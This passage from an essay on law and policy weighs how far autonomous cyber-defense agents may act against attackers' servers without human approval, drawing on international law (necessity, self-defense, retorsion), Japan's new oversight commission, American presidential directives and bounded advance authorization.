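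A state may plead necessity to break an international obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It doesn't have to show who caused the peril, so the plea avoids the attribution problem. The *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that severe attacks on critical infrastructure, including those that threaten public health, could qualify. Ransomware that closed hospitals across a country might therefore justify disabling a foreign server, even if nobody knew who controlled it. For this reason, Stroppa thinks agents are in some respects better suited to necessity than to countermeasures.

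However, the state can't invoke necessity if another lawful response would work, if it contributed substantially to the danger, or if its action would seriously harm another state's essential interests. When the Conti gang's ransomware hit Costa Rica's government in 2022, the president declared a national emergency and asked Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain for technical help (Dias, 2024, *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*). A government that can get such help in time will find it hard to claim that it had no alternative to a strike, but an agent might not know that help was available. France says that invoking necessity is a political decision for each case, which would rule out giving an agent a standing instruction to do so.

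A state may use force in self-defense only in response to an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice distinguishes from lesser uses of force by its scale and effects. A cyber operation that kills people or destroys a lot of property would clearly qualify, while spying or a brief interruption of minor services would not. States disagree about attacks that do great economic damage without physical damage. The United States rejects the court's distinction and claims a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force. Stroppa notes that no state had publicly classified a cyber operation as an armed attack when she wrote, so an agent that did so would be making a decision that governments have avoided for decades.

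The remaining option is **retorsion**, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as sending a warning to foreign hackers, watching them in a decoy or slowing their traffic. The state needn't prove who attacked it or show that the response is proportionate. Stroppa concludes that retorsion is the only form of self-help that agents could carry out without human intervention, provided they stick to clearly lawful acts.

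One of her examples is doubtful. She suggests that an agent might open a way into the adversary's network and leave it unused while officials decide what to do. The entry alone could violate sovereignty under France's position, and it could also alarm a foreign military that discovered it.

Stroppa argues more broadly that agents can't comply with the other rules because a program can't encode qualitative judgments. She had in mind software that follows instructions written by people, and her survey of states' positions runs only to 2022. Language models can now write a detailed assessment of whether a response is proportionate, so her reason is now much weaker. But an agent still often lacks the facts, such as what else the clinic's server does or what diplomats agreed an hour ago. Some of these decisions also belong to governments, however well a machine could reason about them, because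 a state decides for itself which of its interests are essential and what risks it will take to protect them.

### Japan's commission

Japan has built the most elaborate system for authorizing defenders to enter attackers' computers. Two statutes passed in May 2025 let the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, break into servers used in attacks and neutralize them. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that an independent oversight commission opened on April 1, 2026, and that the powers to enter servers took effect on October 1. That day, TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quoted a government official who compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases.

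The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025) sets out the procedure as it stood in the bill:

- The head of the National Police Agency designates qualified officers, who may act when they suspect an attack and need to move immediately to prevent serious harm.
- The officers need the commission's approval beforehand. In an emergency they may act first and notify it afterward.
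- If the target is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.
- The prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces against a sophisticated foreign attack on government or critical infrastructure. This also requires the commission's approval, with the same exception for emergencies.

Consulting the foreign minister will probably be routine, because 99.4% of the attack packets that Japanese agencies observed came from overseas addresses, according to Recorded Future. The minister can judge how another government might react, which network data would not show. The commission's approval protects an officer from prosecution in Japan, but the state where the server is located may still consider the operation a violation of its sovereignty.

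The officers may also have to decide with little evidence. The government's new power to collect communications data won't take effect until November 2027, about 13 months after the power to enter servers. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* explains that the government will identify threats from addresses and traffic patterns, without reading messages' content. This protects privacy, but traffic patterns may not reveal that a clinic still uses the server.

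The powers belong to designated officers, so an agent would presumably be an officer's tool. An agent would fit the normal procedure well if it carried out a particular action that the commission had approved against a particular server. The emergency exception is more worrying. If the agent is ready to act within seconds and the commission needs an hour, there will never be time to ask for approval, and notifying the commission afterward could become the normal procedure. Whether something is an emergency should therefore depend on how soon the harm will occur, not on how fast the agent can respond. Japan could also limit how many emergency operations officers may start before the commission has reviewed the earlier ones.

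Britain may use warrants instead. In a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), Hüsch and Coventry find that carefully bounded warrants are the most plausible way for the state to use private companies for offensive operations, because a warrant could permit a company to do specific things that would otherwise be illegal. They add that such arrangements raise difficult questions under domestic and international law. A warrant could restrict an agent as tightly as Japan's commission does, but only if it named the permitted actions and targets.

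### Two American directives

Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the next year, sorted cyber operations by whose systems they affected and whether the owner had agreed. Its main defensive categories were:

- network defense, which the owner of a system carries out or consents to;
- defensive cyber effects operations, which produce effects outside US government networks to counter an imminent threat or an ongoing attack;
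- nonintrusive defensive countermeasures, a subset of those operations that involves no unauthorized access and causes only the minimum effects needed.

An agent that wasted an attacker's time by responding slowly to the attacking machine would fit the last category, while one that disabled the clinic's server would be conducting a defensive cyber effects operation. Software can check part of this scheme against a list of who owns each system and who has consented, but it would struggle to determine what counts as "minimum effects".

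The directive also required the president's approval for operations reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or serious harm to foreign relations. In an emergency, the defense secretary could act without that approval under certain conditions. Stroppa notes that officials also had to consider whether law enforcement or passive defense would be enough.

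These definitions no longer govern American operations. President Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, which reportedly made it easier for the defense secretary to approve operations without going through the White House. The old categories are still a useful model for setting an agent's limits, because they separate what the owner has agreed to from what only the state can authorize.

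The Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) explains that the original drafters left them out because they were short of time and worried about complicating an already difficult subject. The Pentagon kept the exclusion when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

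The directive therefore requires special review for a missile that picks its own targets, but not for a cyber agent that picks which servers to act on. The law of armed conflict and the president's rules on cyber operations still apply to the agent. The exclusion was originally made for practical reasons, which give no grounds for thinking that cyber agents need less human judgment.

### Permission in advance

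Preset autonomy assumes that a person who approves a class of actions has approved each action in it. Computer-crime law already works roughly this way on the owner's own network. The hospital can authorize its agent to suspend any account that meets certain conditions, without anyone approving each suspension.

Courts sometimes grant similar permission for other people's computers. The FBI's PlugX warrants could cover thousands of machines that nobody had identified when the judges signed them, because every machine would receive the same tested command.

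Critics of advance authorization reply that nobody can judge proportionality before the attack, because a countermeasure must be commensurate with an injury that hasn't happened yet. The problem is worse in self-defense, where proportionality depends on how much force it takes to end the attack, and this changes as the attack unfolds. Stroppa adds that a state may take urgent countermeasures only in light of the particular circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a standing order.

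This reply is strong but doesn't apply to every action. Stroppa herself quotes two legal scholars, Newton and May, who describe proportionality in countermeasures as "a prohibition against excesses" rather than a demand for exact equivalence. If they are right, officials can compare the most harm an action could do with the smallest injury that would trigger it, instead of predicting each case. If the harm wouldn't be excessive even then, every use of the action will be proportionate.

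For example, officials might let an agent slow traffic from a foreign server to a government network for ten minutes, but only after an attack has shut an emergency department for an hour. At worst, people who use that server to reach the network would face a ten-minute delay, which is easy to justify. Disabling the server for ten minutes is harder to justify because officials don't know what else it does. If it dispatches ambulances, someone could die. Advance approval works when the approver can set an upper limit on the possible harm, which is usually impossible for actions on a stranger's computer.

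Officials could also shorten the time between approval and action. After an attack has begun, a minister or a commission might authorize an agent to take one tested action against six named servers for the next 48 hours. By then, people would have had time to ask who was responsible, what the servers were for and whether the foreign government would help. The agent would still act within seconds whenever one of the servers became active. If the attackers moved to a seventh server, the agent would have to stop and ask for approval, which might give them an hour. In the meantime, it could block the new server's traffic at the edge of its own network, which needs nobody else's permission.
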